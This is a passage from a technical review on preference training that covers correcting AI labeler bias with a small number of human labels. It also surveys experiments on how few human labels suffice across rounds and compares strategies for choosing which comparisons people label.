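| The same labels with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.71 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, the correction roughly matched training on four times as many human labels. For SD1.5, mixing in AI labels without the correction was worse than using the 1,250 human labels alone. The value of human labels is hard to judge from the HPDv2 results, because quadrupling their number barely changed the score.

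People also compared the images without knowing which model made them. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO to uncorrected mixing 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% for general preference. They preferred training on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO by 54.0% to 46.0% for general preference. These comparisons are the best evidence for the correction, since people supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. But the raters did not compare DeDPO with training on the 1,250 human labels alone, so the evidence that AI labels added anything comes only from automatic scores.

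Pham and colleagues also replaced the AI labels with increasingly random ones. When the labels were no better than coin flips, DeDPO scored 21.65, better than uncorrected mixing at 21.56 but worse than the human labels alone at 21.76. This is consistent with the math of the correction, which removes the bias from useless labels but adds noise. But a weak image model that agreed with people only 50% of the time did much better than the coin flips and came close to the result with Qwen2.5-VL. Average agreement with people therefore only imperfectly predicts how useful a labeler will be in training.

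### When the correction fails

Canceling the bias depends on choosing the pairs for human labeling at random. Suppose the AI labeler overrates long answers by 40 points on 2,000 of 20,000 pairs and has no bias on the rest, for an average bias of 4 points. A developer who suspects the 2,000 pairs might use 500 of 1,000 human labels on them and the other 500 on the remaining pairs. The AI labeler's average error on the human-labeled sample would then be 20 points, and subtracting it would overcorrect by 16 points.

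The solution is to weight each human-labeled pair by one divided by its chance of selection, as Wang and Li do. The suspicious pairs each had a 1 in 4 chance and the others 1 in 36, so the weights are 4 and 36. The weighted average error is $500\times4\times40/20{,}000=4$ points, the correct value. Any plan that targets human labels at uncertain cases, like the one in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), needs such weights. If the choice of each comparison depends on the results of earlier ones, the analysis must also account for that, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) does. Weighting can't help if annotators skip hard pairs for reasons the developer doesn't know.

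Subtracting the labeler's average error can make some ratings worse when the error differs between kinds of prompt. Suppose the labeler overrates long answers by 30 points on household questions and underrates them by 10 on coding questions, with equal numbers of each. On average, it overrates long answers by 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from all their ratings still leaves them overrated by 20 on household questions, and they are now underrated by 20 instead of 10 on coding questions. Mozer shows that more human labels can't fix this, because they only make the estimate of the average more precise.

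Separate corrections for each kind of prompt fix this problem, but they need more labels. At 20% disagreement, a correction based on 1,000 labels has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, while ten corrections based on 100 labels each have margins of about 8.8. The problem affects Debiased DPO and DeDPO less because they correct the loss pair by pair, so the policy can learn different corrections for household and coding questions. They still need enough human labels for each kind of question, and Pham and colleagues expect less benefit when the errors are specific to individual cases.

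The AI labeler also must not have trained on the human labels used to correct it. If it has, it will agree with them more often than it agrees with people on new pairs, and the correction will be too small. Pham and colleagues suggest this is why DeDPO helped least, raising the score only from 21.79 to 21.84, when the image generator being trained also labeled the dataset's image pairs. A preference loop therefore can't simply reuse retained human labels to correct the current reward model if they helped train it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) avoids this problem by splitting the human labels into groups, training a labeler on all but one group, measuring its error on the group left out, and repeating for each group.

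Some developers correct a suspected bias without measuring it, as Chen and colleagues did with their length penalty. That worked well in their loop, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a case where a similar approach did harm. On a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores, so removing the supposed length bias made it harder to identify the best summaries. Human labels can show how much of the AI labeler's preference for length people share.

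### Why each round needs a new estimate

A correction measures one labeler's errors on one set of responses, and both can change between rounds. If the old human-labeled pairs contain only bleach answers, they can't show how much the AI labeler overrates boiling water. Reweighting the old pairs helps only if the earlier policy sometimes gave the new answer. Suppose it gave that answer in 1 of every 1,000 responses, and the current policy gives it 60% of the time. Each old response with that answer would need a weight of 600, and 1,000 pairs would contain about two such responses. Xia and colleagues limited their weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, which reduces noise but could not make up for a change this large.

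Mozer points out that companies often update their models without notice, so the labeler can change even if the developer never retrains it. Rerunning the current labeler on old human-labeled pairs costs little and shows its errors on those responses, but not its errors on the responses the policy writes now.

Reusing an old estimate can also let errors build up across rounds, as uncorrected bias does. Suppose each round's labels replace the old ones, and each new labeler inherits the current model's bias and adds 5 points of its own. Subtracting 5 points every round keeps the bias at zero. If later labelers add 8 points, each round leaves another 3 points uncorrected, and the bias reaches 24 points after eight rounds. Estimating the bias again each round would measure the whole error, including any part inherited from earlier rounds.

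Even if the labeler's added bias never changed, the old estimate would contain a sampling error. With 1,000 labels and 20% disagreement, that error is typically about 1.4 points. Reusing the estimate for nine rounds repeats the error in the same direction, so it adds up to about 13 points. With 1,000 fresh human labels in each round, the error stays near 1.4 points because each estimate replaces the last. These figures come from a simple model, and neither Xia and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues tested their methods in a loop that retrains the labeler between rounds.

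## How few human labels have been enough in experiments

In several experiments, human labels made up only 6% to 15% of the original dataset, and the results came close to those from the whole set. But 15% may still be too small a share for a preference loop, because some of the experiments ran a single round and some never updated the policy. The standard for "enough" also varied, from matching a fully labeled dataset to beating no human data.

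### A few human examples in a single round

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, studied two tasks: fact verification (deciding whether a text supports a claim) and answering questions about a text. They used GPT-3.5 to write synthetic examples from the source texts of eight human-made datasets, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on fixed-size mixtures of human and synthetic examples, so each synthetic example replaced a human one.

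On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones did little harm, but replacing the last 10% often did more damage than replacing the first 90%. The researchers tested this last 10% more closely, using 5,000 examples, or 500 for one small dataset. Performance dropped clearly between 97.5% and 100% synthetic data, so training on 5,000 examples worked reliably better when 125 of them were human than when none were. The general pattern held with other models and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, though the number of human examples needed may vary by language.

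Even the fully synthetic sets had some human input, because the prompts given to GPT-3.5 included examples from the human data. The synthetic questions were longer than the human ones and copied more wording from the source text. A few human examples may have been enough to teach the model the usual form of a question and answer, which it only has to learn once.

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples would match 200 human ones. They fitted a curve in which performance rises with the logarithm of the number of synthetic examples. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and used the curve to find how much more synthetic data would have given the same gain.

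| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact verification) | 237 | 1 |
| ROPES (question answering) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (fact verification) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (question answering) | 36,901 | 185 |

These estimates are very rough because, on a logarithmic curve, a small difference in performance corresponds to a huge difference in data. The middle half of the FairyTaleQA estimates runs from about 15,000 to 813,000. The paper's summary, that a little human data is worth at least ten times as much synthetic data, doesn't fit FEVER, where performance had leveled off.

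Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference pair costs 65 to 130 times as much as a synthetic one. If the same ratio applied here, human examples would be the better purchase for FairyTaleQA and synthetic ones for FEVER and ROPES, while the two would be about equally good value for WANLI.

The experiment covers one round of fine-tuning on complete examples. It has no labeler that learns from its own earlier labels, so it can't show whether 2.5% human data would stop errors from building up.

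### The best share depends on the budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fixed the budget instead of the dataset size. They set a notional price of $1 for an accurate label and $0.10 for a weak label from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They trained Llama 3 8B on yes-or-no language tasks, using the weak labels first and then the accurate ones. The table gives the best mixture at each budget.

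| Budget | Weak share of labels in the best mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A developer with very little money does best to buy only weak labels, because the few accurate ones it could afford wouldn't be enough to train the model. A mixture is best at intermediate budgets, and weak labels stop being worth buying once there is plenty of money. At $257, the best mixture has about 135 accurate labels and 1,200 weak ones, so accurate labels are a tenth of the total but take about half the money.

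The right share also depends on the model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, larger models needed fewer accurate labels, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only 10, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Such models can already answer most of the questions, so a few labels are enough to show them the task. A preference labeler that mispredicts what people like may need many more.

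The accurate labels here were the datasets' own answers, so they were less noisy than human preferences. The budgets also seem to omit the 8,000 accurate labels that the small model first learned from, which at $1 each would cost more than the largest budget in the table.

### A human start followed by self-labeling

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, tested whether a reward model can label most of its own training data. They trained it on 15% of a labeled dataset, hid the remaining labels, and had the model predict them. They then retrained it on the predictions it was most confident about and repeated the cycle. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) uses a similar confidence filter and explains that a model retrained on all of its own labels learns nothing new.

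The loop ran for three iterations and kept the pairs selected in earlier ones. The table shows accuracy averaged over Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B.

| Dataset | 15% of labels | After self-labeling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (assistant replies) | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Summarize | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Stack Overflow | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

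Self-labeling raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, to 0.3 points below the result with all the labels. In 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, it gave higher accuracy than using all the labels. Three of the datasets have human labels, but the UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4.

This result is impressive, but self-labeling may not explain all of it. The first model estimated separately whether each answer was good, while the later ones trained directly on comparisons, which suits the test better. On Stack Overflow, Llama 3 8B scored 69% both with 15% of the labels and with all of them, so there was no shortage of human data for self-labeling to make up for.

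The gains also varied between loops. Huang and colleagues report that the first loop added about 4.5 points on average, while the second added the least and one model lost accuracy. They attribute this to the model selecting more of the easy pairs it could already judge. In the third loop they switched to harder pairs, and accuracy rose again.

Most importantly, the responses never changed. The researchers trained a policy only after the reward model was finished, and they left out further cycles because of the compute they required. The reward model therefore never had to judge responses that a policy had learned to write by exploiting the reward model's errors.

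Carefully choosing which pairs people label can further reduce the share of human labels needed. *RLTHF* (2025) reports raising accuracy on HH-RLHF from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with people labeling 6% of the data.

### A smaller start, with a policy that changes

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, did update the policy. They trained a version of Mistral 7B with DPO on 2,000 pairs, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback, then ran three rounds of self-labeling on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the policy generated two responses per prompt, and its implicit reward model determined which was preferred. They softened the labels for the 10% of pairs with the least confident labels so that training relied on them less.

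The final policy had a length-controlled win rate of 15.4% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO on the 2,000 pairs alone gave 9.0%, and Zephyr-7B, which started from the same base model and trained on all of UltraFeedback, reached 11.8%. The starting labels came from GPT-4, as they did in Chen and colleagues' replay experiment, so the result shows how much a few labels from a stronger AI labeler can improve a policy, although Kim and colleagues present it as success with very little human labeling.

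The comparison with Zephyr is also uneven because Zephyr trained on other models' responses, while this policy trained on its own. That difference probably explains some of the policy's advantage. A fairer test would have had GPT-4 label the policy's new responses in every round.

The researchers also varied the number of starting labels. The table shows length-controlled win rates after DPO on those labels and after two self-labeling rounds.

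| Starting labels | Share of UltraFeedback | DPO on these labels only | After two self-labeling rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 0.8% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| About 1,000 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 2,000 | 3.3% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| About 6,000 | 10% | 11.4% | 18.5% |

Self-labeling helped however many human labels the policy started with, but it didn't make up for starting with few. The policy that began with 6,000 labels finished 8 points ahead of the one that began with 500, a wider gap than before self-labeling. These figures show no sign that 3.3% was a natural stopping point.

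It is unclear whether the third round helped. With 2,000 starting labels, the length-controlled win rate was 16.2% after two rounds and 15.4% after three, while the ordinary win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%. This could mean that answers got longer without getting better. It could also be chance, because three different samples of 2,000 starting labels gave length-controlled rates between 13.8% and 16.4% after two rounds.

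### Human labels in every round

Work on images and speech comes closer to re-anchoring, because every round included human labels. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) began with 50,000 human choices between images, about 6% of the Pick-a-Pic dataset. In each later round, the image generator made eight images per prompt and used its implicit reward model to label the best and worst. The researchers mixed the original human pairs into the new data at a ratio of 0.25.

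After three rounds, the smaller of the two generators scored higher on most automatic measures than one trained on the full dataset. The exception was PickScore, a reward model trained on the same kind of human choices, which gave it 21.00, compared with 21.07 for the generator trained on the full dataset.

When the researchers left out the human pairs, PickScore fell from 20.89 after the first round to 20.86 after the second, whereas it rose to 20.95 with the pairs included. The other two reported measures still improved, but by less. The researchers call this a significant drop, which is too strong for the scores alone. They also saw images from different random starting points become alike, and this loss of variety is more worrying. They say the generator's labels were less accurate too, but give no figure.

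In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used only human labels to train a Korean text-to-speech model to sound more natural in its pitch and phrasing. In each of three rounds, people compared 200 new pairs of recordings. The researchers trained the model on those pairs with DPO, then discarded the pairs before the next round.

| Model | Listener rating (Elo) | Character error rate |
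|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1150 | 2.9% |
| Round 1 | 1097 | 5.8% |
| Round 2 | 1190 | 3.6% |
| Round 3 | 1064 | 3.3% |

Only the second round beat the starting model. Its 40-point lead means listeners would prefer it about 56% of the time, but the ratings come from only 596 votes across nine systems, so even that lead could be due to chance. Shin and colleagues suggest that later pairs improved the model less because it was already close to what listeners wanted. That could explain why the ratings stopped rising, but not why they fell below the starting model's.

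The researchers conclude that a few hundred pairs per round are enough. The evidence for this is weak, except in comparison with their reinforcement learning runs, which optimized automatic measures and produced much less natural speech. Using only human labels did not guarantee progress in this experiment, probably because 200 labels a round are few and the researchers never reused them.

### Human guidance over eight rounds

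The longest of these experiments is the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, in which human-verified labels guided AI labelers. Liu and colleagues started with an existing set of 80,000 preference pairs. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs in all, less than 2% of the 26 million in the final training set. The human share may have been much lower, because the team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, or around 100,000 in total.

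The human labels were few but had a large influence. They guided the AI labelers and trained a separate reward model, which helped decide in the final stage which existing labels to keep and which to reverse. People who checked samples of these decisions agreed with 86% of the labels kept and 92% of the reversals.

To measure what the humans contributed, the researchers repeated the first eight rounds using only AI labelers and the current reward model to filter the data. The table shows the reward model's average benchmark score.

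| Round | With human guidance | AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| 1 | 74.0 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 74.8 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
| 8 | 79.0 | 74.2 |

The gap grew from 2.5 points after one round to 4.8 after eight. When the researchers also reversed labels that the checks had rejected and added those pairs to the training data, the final scores were 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without. The AI-only loop gained little, but it didn't collapse, possibly in part because it filtered existing responses and had no policy producing new ones.

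This is good evidence that human judgment can remain valuable over many rounds. But it doesn't show that 2% is enough, because the comparison ended before the automatic stage added most of the data. The dataset had only about a million pairs at that point, so people may have verified anywhere from about a tenth to nearly half of them.

The results also depended heavily on how the annotators worked. In a one-round test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. When annotators also had a description of what a good answer needed, the score rose to 72.1. With the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants, it reached 74.2. A developer who buys quick, unaided judgments can expect much less improvement from the same number of labels.

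### Why the percentages don't carry over to long loops

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared several proportions of human labels over three or more rounds of preference training. Kim and colleagues compared four sizes of starting set, but they ran two rounds and used GPT-4's labels. Liu and colleagues ran eight rounds but only compared training with and without human guidance. The table shows how much the available results differ.

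| Source | Human data | Task | Rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and May | 2.5% (125 of 5,000) | Fact verification and question answering | 1 | Reliably better than no human data |
| Mallen and Belrose | 0% to 100%, depending on budget; labels are the datasets' answers | Yes-or-no language tasks | 1 | About 10% was best at a budget of $257 |
| Huang and colleagues | 15% at the start, then none; GPT-4 labels in one of four datasets | Reward modeling on fixed responses | 3 | 0.3 points below the full set on average |
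| Kim and colleagues | 3.3% at the start, then none; labels from GPT-4 | Chat | 3 | Higher win rate than a model trained on the full set |
| He and colleagues (SAIL) | 6% of the dataset, reused every round | Image generation | 2 or 3 | Beat the full set on most automatic scores |
| Shin and colleagues | 100% (200 new pairs per round) | Speech | 3 | Only round 2 beat the starting model |
| Liu and colleagues | Fewer than 500,000 of about 1 million pairs | Reward modeling on fixed responses | 8 | 83.0, compared with 74.5 without people |

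The percentage of human labels is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset, because sampling noise depends on the number of labels. The human data in the table ranges from 125 examples to possibly hundreds of thousands of pairs. A developer who copied the 3.3% figure with a dataset of 3,000 pairs would start with only about 100 labels.

When human labels are collected only at the start, their share of all labels also shrinks as the loop continues. Kim and colleagues' 2,000 human labels were 3.3% of the total across their three rounds, but ten more rounds of 30,000 self-labeled pairs would reduce that to about 0.6%.

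Finally, a short experiment can barely show whether a given share of human labels is useful. In the earlier toy model, every labeler adds a fixed amount of bias, and each round's data replaces the previous round's. The next table gives the accumulated bias as a multiple of that fixed amount.

| Round | No human labels | 5% human share | 20% human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 49.0 | 17.5 | 4.0 |

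After three rounds, a loop with 5% human labels looks almost the same as one with none. By round 50, it has about a third as much bias as the loop with none, but still more than four times as much as a loop with 20%. Most of the experiments stopped by round 3, when the difference between these shares could easily be too small to show up in a benchmark score.

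## Which comparisons and which rounds should get the human labels

A human label is most useful where it corrects a mistake that the AI labeler or the policy would otherwise make. If a developer spreads 1,000 human labels at random over a round's 21,000 comparisons, most of them will only confirm labels that were already right. The developer doesn't know where the mistakes are, so most selection methods choose comparisons that a model is uncertain about. This finds some mistakes efficiently but misses the ones a model makes confidently.

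### What a small margin means

DPO provides a measure of uncertainty that needs no labels. The implicit reward margin, $m$, is the policy's DPO score for one response minus its score for another response to the same prompt. The policy implicitly predicts that people prefer the first response with probability $\sigma(m)$. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that training has made the correct wool rug answer eight times as likely as it was under the reference copy, and the boiling water answer six times as likely. The margin is then $0.1\times\ln(8/6)\approx0.03$, so the policy has barely learned to distinguish the two answers and predicts only a 50.7% chance that people prefer the correct one.

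Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) explain in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* why labels on pairs with small margins should be useful. The strength of a DPO update is proportional to one minus the probability the policy gave to the label. A label the policy predicted with 95% confidence has a tenth of the effect of one predicted with 50% confidence. But a label that contradicts a 95% prediction has almost twice the effect of a label on a pair where the policy was at 50%. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins is therefore best only if the policy is rarely both confident and wrong.

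### Small margins compared with random and large ones

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B after initial training on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. The policy generated eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, which gave 28 possible pairs per prompt. The researchers had one pair per prompt labeled, choosing the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest margin, or the first two responses. PairRM, the gold reward model, supplied all the labels, so none came from people.

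On AlpacaEval 2.0, small-margin pairs produced better policies than random pairs, and large-margin pairs produced worse ones. When the researchers ranked pairs across prompts, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate, while adding the 5,000 with the smallest margins raised it. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, the policy trained on small-margin pairs improved every round. The policy trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse.

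Using PairRM as the labeler probably makes the small-margin rule look better than it would with human labelers. PairRM applies one fixed standard even to very close comparisons, but people disagree most on those. A label helps when the margin is small because the policy hasn't learned what people want, but it adds little when the two responses really are about equally good. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated all labels as equally costly, although some comparisons take more effort to judge.

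### Conflicting results from 2026

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) supports a refined version of the small-margin rule. The method puts a confidence interval around each pair's score difference and requests labels for pairs whose interval includes zero. Suppose the estimated lead is 3 points, give or take 2, for one pair, and 0.2 points, give or take 0.5, for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its interval excludes zero, so the winner is almost certain. The second interval includes zero, so that pair should get the label. Zhao and Jun prove that, under certain conditions, the main term in the number of labels the method needs is within a constant factor of the minimum. In their tests on real preference datasets, it needed fewer labels than existing methods.

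Their goal is to identify the winner of every pair, which may not be worth the labels it takes. If people prefer one response 55% of the time, it takes about 400 labels on that pair alone to be reasonably sure which one they prefer. Labels on similar pairs can reduce that number, but choosing the wrong response would do little harm. The theory also assumes that the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly. If it can't, its confidence intervals can exclude the true values.

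Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 open models, chose one pair, and had a large language model annotate it in place of a human. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

| How they chose pairs | Policy after DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
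|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertainty about the winner | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large predicted quality gap, first method | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large predicted quality gap, second method | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Selecting uncertain pairs was worse than random selection for DPO, and its advantage for reward models was too small to be significant.

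These results show which pairs make good training data, but not which pairs need a human label. DPO learns from the contrast between a strong response and a weak one. A large-gap pair provides that contrast even when the label is obvious, and an AI labeler can usually get an obvious label right. A developer can therefore train on large-gap pairs with AI labels and reserve the human labels for pairs that the AI labeler is likely to get wrong.

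In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from selecting which comparisons to label. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using reward models and GPT-5 models as labelers. Their selection method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest margins. Its win rates were no better than random selection's, and each cycle of labeling and training took about 20 times as long.

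The method did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on randomly selected pairs, some runs collapsed, and average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with one reward model as the labeler and 12.4 with another. When the method chose the pairs, accuracy hardly changed. Because the method favored large margins, the experiment provides little evidence about small ones. It does show that random selection is hard to improve on when the pairs come from the current policy.

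### Finding the AI labeler's mistakes

*RLTHF* describes a method that uses an AI labeler's own labels to find its likely mistakes:

1. An AI labeler, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair, following a written description of the task.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels. For each pair, the developer then calculates how far the response that the AI labeler chose outscores the one it rejected.
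3. The developer ranks the pairs by this lead. At the top, the reward model strongly agrees with the AI label. At the bottom, it contradicts the label despite having trained on it, usually because the label conflicts with the pattern in the others.
4. The developer reverses the labels at the very bottom automatically, and people label the pairs just above them.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human-labeled pairs, repeating each one four times, and on AI-labeled pairs from higher in the ranking. Many of the doubtful pairs are left out.
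6. The process repeats from step 2 with the new reward model.

The researchers ran these steps on a random quarter of each dataset and collected new human labels for 4% of that quarter in each iteration. They then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. In total, they used human labels for 6% of the 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of assistant replies, and 7% of the 93,000 pairs in TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. The table gives the accuracy of the labels or reward model, and the resulting policy's win rate against the model before DPO, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

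| Labels | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR accuracy | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 74.7% | 49.2% | 78.8% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with "human" labels on random pairs | – | 52.5% | – | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 89.6% | 58.1% | 88.0% | 62.3% |
| All "human" | – | 55.7% | – | 60.2% |

In a test on HH-RLHF with GPT-4o mini as the labeler, adding a few human labels to the right pairs had almost no effect by itself. Accuracy after five iterations was 75.7% without human labels and 75.8% with them. It reached 87.7% with the full method, which also repeated the human labels to give them more weight and left out doubtful pairs to remove many of the AI labels that might contradict the human ones.

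These results probably overstate what the same number of real human labels would achieve. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, but the researchers first trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). This made the labels more consistent, and so easier for another reward model to predict. It also raised the win rate of the comparison policy, which was trained on all the HH-RLHF labels, from 51.0% to 55.7%.

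### Generating more informative pairs

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the policy writes responses, rather than selecting from those it has already written. Half the time, the current policy writes both responses as usual. Otherwise, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further in the direction of its training so far, and the other from a version pulled back toward the reference copy. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that training has made ten times as likely gets about 26% more weight in the first version and 21% less in the second.

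Feng and colleagues show that the most informative comparisons are between responses that are close in quality but different in content. A comparison is more informative when its label has a higher variance, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that people prefer the first response. This variance is 0.25 when the responses are equally good and about 0.1 when one scores two points higher. A comparison is also more informative when the two scores depend differently on the model's parameters, and the scores of nearly identical responses depend on them in almost the same way. Feng and colleagues also prove that with an idealized version of their sampling method, DPO updates point approximately in the direction that most improves the policy by people's standards, allowing for the usual penalty on moving away from the reference copy.

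The PILAF experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, with a Skywork reward model in place of human annotators. In the second round of iterative DPO, PILAF matched the final reward of the other sampling methods with about 40% less labeling and training. By the end of the round, its average reward was −9.80, compared with −10.16 for ordinary sampling, and its KL divergence from the reference copy was 25.0 instead of 35.2. Generating each pair took about 1.5 times as much computation, which adds little expense if people supply the labels.

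The saving comes from a single round in which the reward model labeled every pair, so it may differ in a loop with mostly AI labels. The method has no effect when the policy and the reference copy are the same, as they are in the first round, so a developer who resets the reference copy to the latest policy before generating each round's responses would gain nothing from it.

### Early rounds or late ones

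Yang and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed budget over three rounds, using small-margin selection throughout. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | PairRM as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

They recommend a decreasing budget because early labels improve the policy that writes the later responses. But the decreasing budget scored best only with GPT-4 as the judge. Equal budgets scored slightly higher with PairRM, the stand-in for people in this experiment. AlpacaEval 2.0 has only 805 prompts, so both differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence against an increasing budget is somewhat better, because it came last with both judges.

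Two results suggest that a developer shouldn't use all the labels at once. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, three rounds of small-margin selection produced a better policy than a single round that used all 30,000 prompts. In *RLTHF*, spreading the human labels over several batches, rather than collecting them all at the start, raised accuracy by up to 4.2% by the fourth iteration. Batches of 4% of the working set were not clearly better than batches of 8%, and the researchers recommend about two batches to save time and computation.

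The responses in the RLTHF experiment never changed, so the benefit of spreading out the labels came from updating the reward model, which then helped find other mistakes. When the policy changes between rounds, spreading out the labels also lets later batches cover the policy's new responses.

In a long loop, the developer also has to keep collecting human labels. Turgeman and Tirer's convergence criterion can't be met if the collection stops. To show the practical effect, the next table uses the earlier toy model of labeler bias, with each round's data replacing the last. It compares three ways of spreading the same number of human labels over 50 rounds, starting from a policy with no bias, and gives bias as a multiple of the amount each labeler adds.

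| Human share | Bias after 10 rounds | Bias after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the first 10 rounds, then none | 3.6 | 43.6 |
| 4% in every round | 8.0 | 20.9 |
| 20% in every fifth round | 7.2 | 17.9 |

Using all the labels early keeps the bias lowest at first, but the bias then grows by the full amount every round. Labeling every fifth round works about as well as labeling every round. Its final figure looks slightly better partly because round 50 is a labeled round. Just before that round, the bias is 21.3.

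Collecting more labels early is therefore compatible with the need to keep collecting them. In a three-round run, bias has little time to build up, so putting more labels in the first round is reasonable. In a longer run, a developer can still do that but should save enough of the budget for regular batches of human labels until the end.

### Errors the labeler makes with confidence

The main objection to uncertainty-based selection is that it misses confident errors. If the AI labeler confidently picks an answer that recommends boiling water for a wool rug, no person will ever see that comparison. Yang and colleagues' data suggests that such errors are common. When they picked the largest-margin pair for each prompt, the policy's implicit prediction still disagreed with PairRM 37% of the time. Small-margin selection would have left those errors uncorrected.

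Human labels also change the policy more when it is confidently wrong. Averaged over many labels, DPO changes a pair's margin in proportion to $q-p$, where $q$ is the share of people who prefer the first response and $p$ is the policy's prediction of that share. Suppose 90% of people prefer the correct wool rug answer. If the policy predicts 50%, the difference is 0.4, but if it predicts 5%, the difference is 0.85. When people are evenly split on a pair, a policy that predicts 50% learns nothing from the labels on average, even though its margin is zero.

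Qi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that these corrections are valuable. They used a DPO-trained model to select the 10% of pairs in existing datasets where the labeled winner had the smallest lead over the loser, with negative leads counted as smaller than zero. If the model's ranking was the reverse of the label on at least a tenth of the pairs, as is likely, then it was the reverse on every pair they selected. On SHP, a set of 385,000 human preferences, a policy trained on the selected tenth had a length-controlled win rate of 17.9%, compared with 16.6% for a random tenth and 17.8% for the full dataset. But this method requires all the pairs to be labeled already, and the researchers warn that a biased model can pass its bias on to the selection.

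RLTHF misses consistent errors for a related reason. If the AI labeler always prefers boiling water, the reward model learns the same preference from its labels. Those pairs then rank near the top, as if they were correct, and go into the next training set. The method can find labels that break the AI labeler's usual pattern, but it can't detect when the pattern itself is wrong. As a safeguard, people check a sample from the top of the ranking, which is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. A check of this size would reveal a labeler that had misunderstood the task, but a problem affecting 1% of the pairs would appear only once or twice.

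A second AI model might detect errors that the first makes confidently. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labeled images and text, and a model then estimated how likely each label was to be wrong so that people could review the likeliest errors. Using a different model for this check usually gave the best results, although GPT-4o was often nearly as good at checking its own labels. These were classification tasks with known answers. For preferences, a second model may share the first one's bias toward long or agreeable responses, so its agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right.

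### Dividing 1,000 labels

Part of the budget should therefore go to a random sample, so that every pair has a chance of getting a human label no matter how confident the models are. Correcting the AI labeler's average error also requires either a random sample or known selection probabilities.

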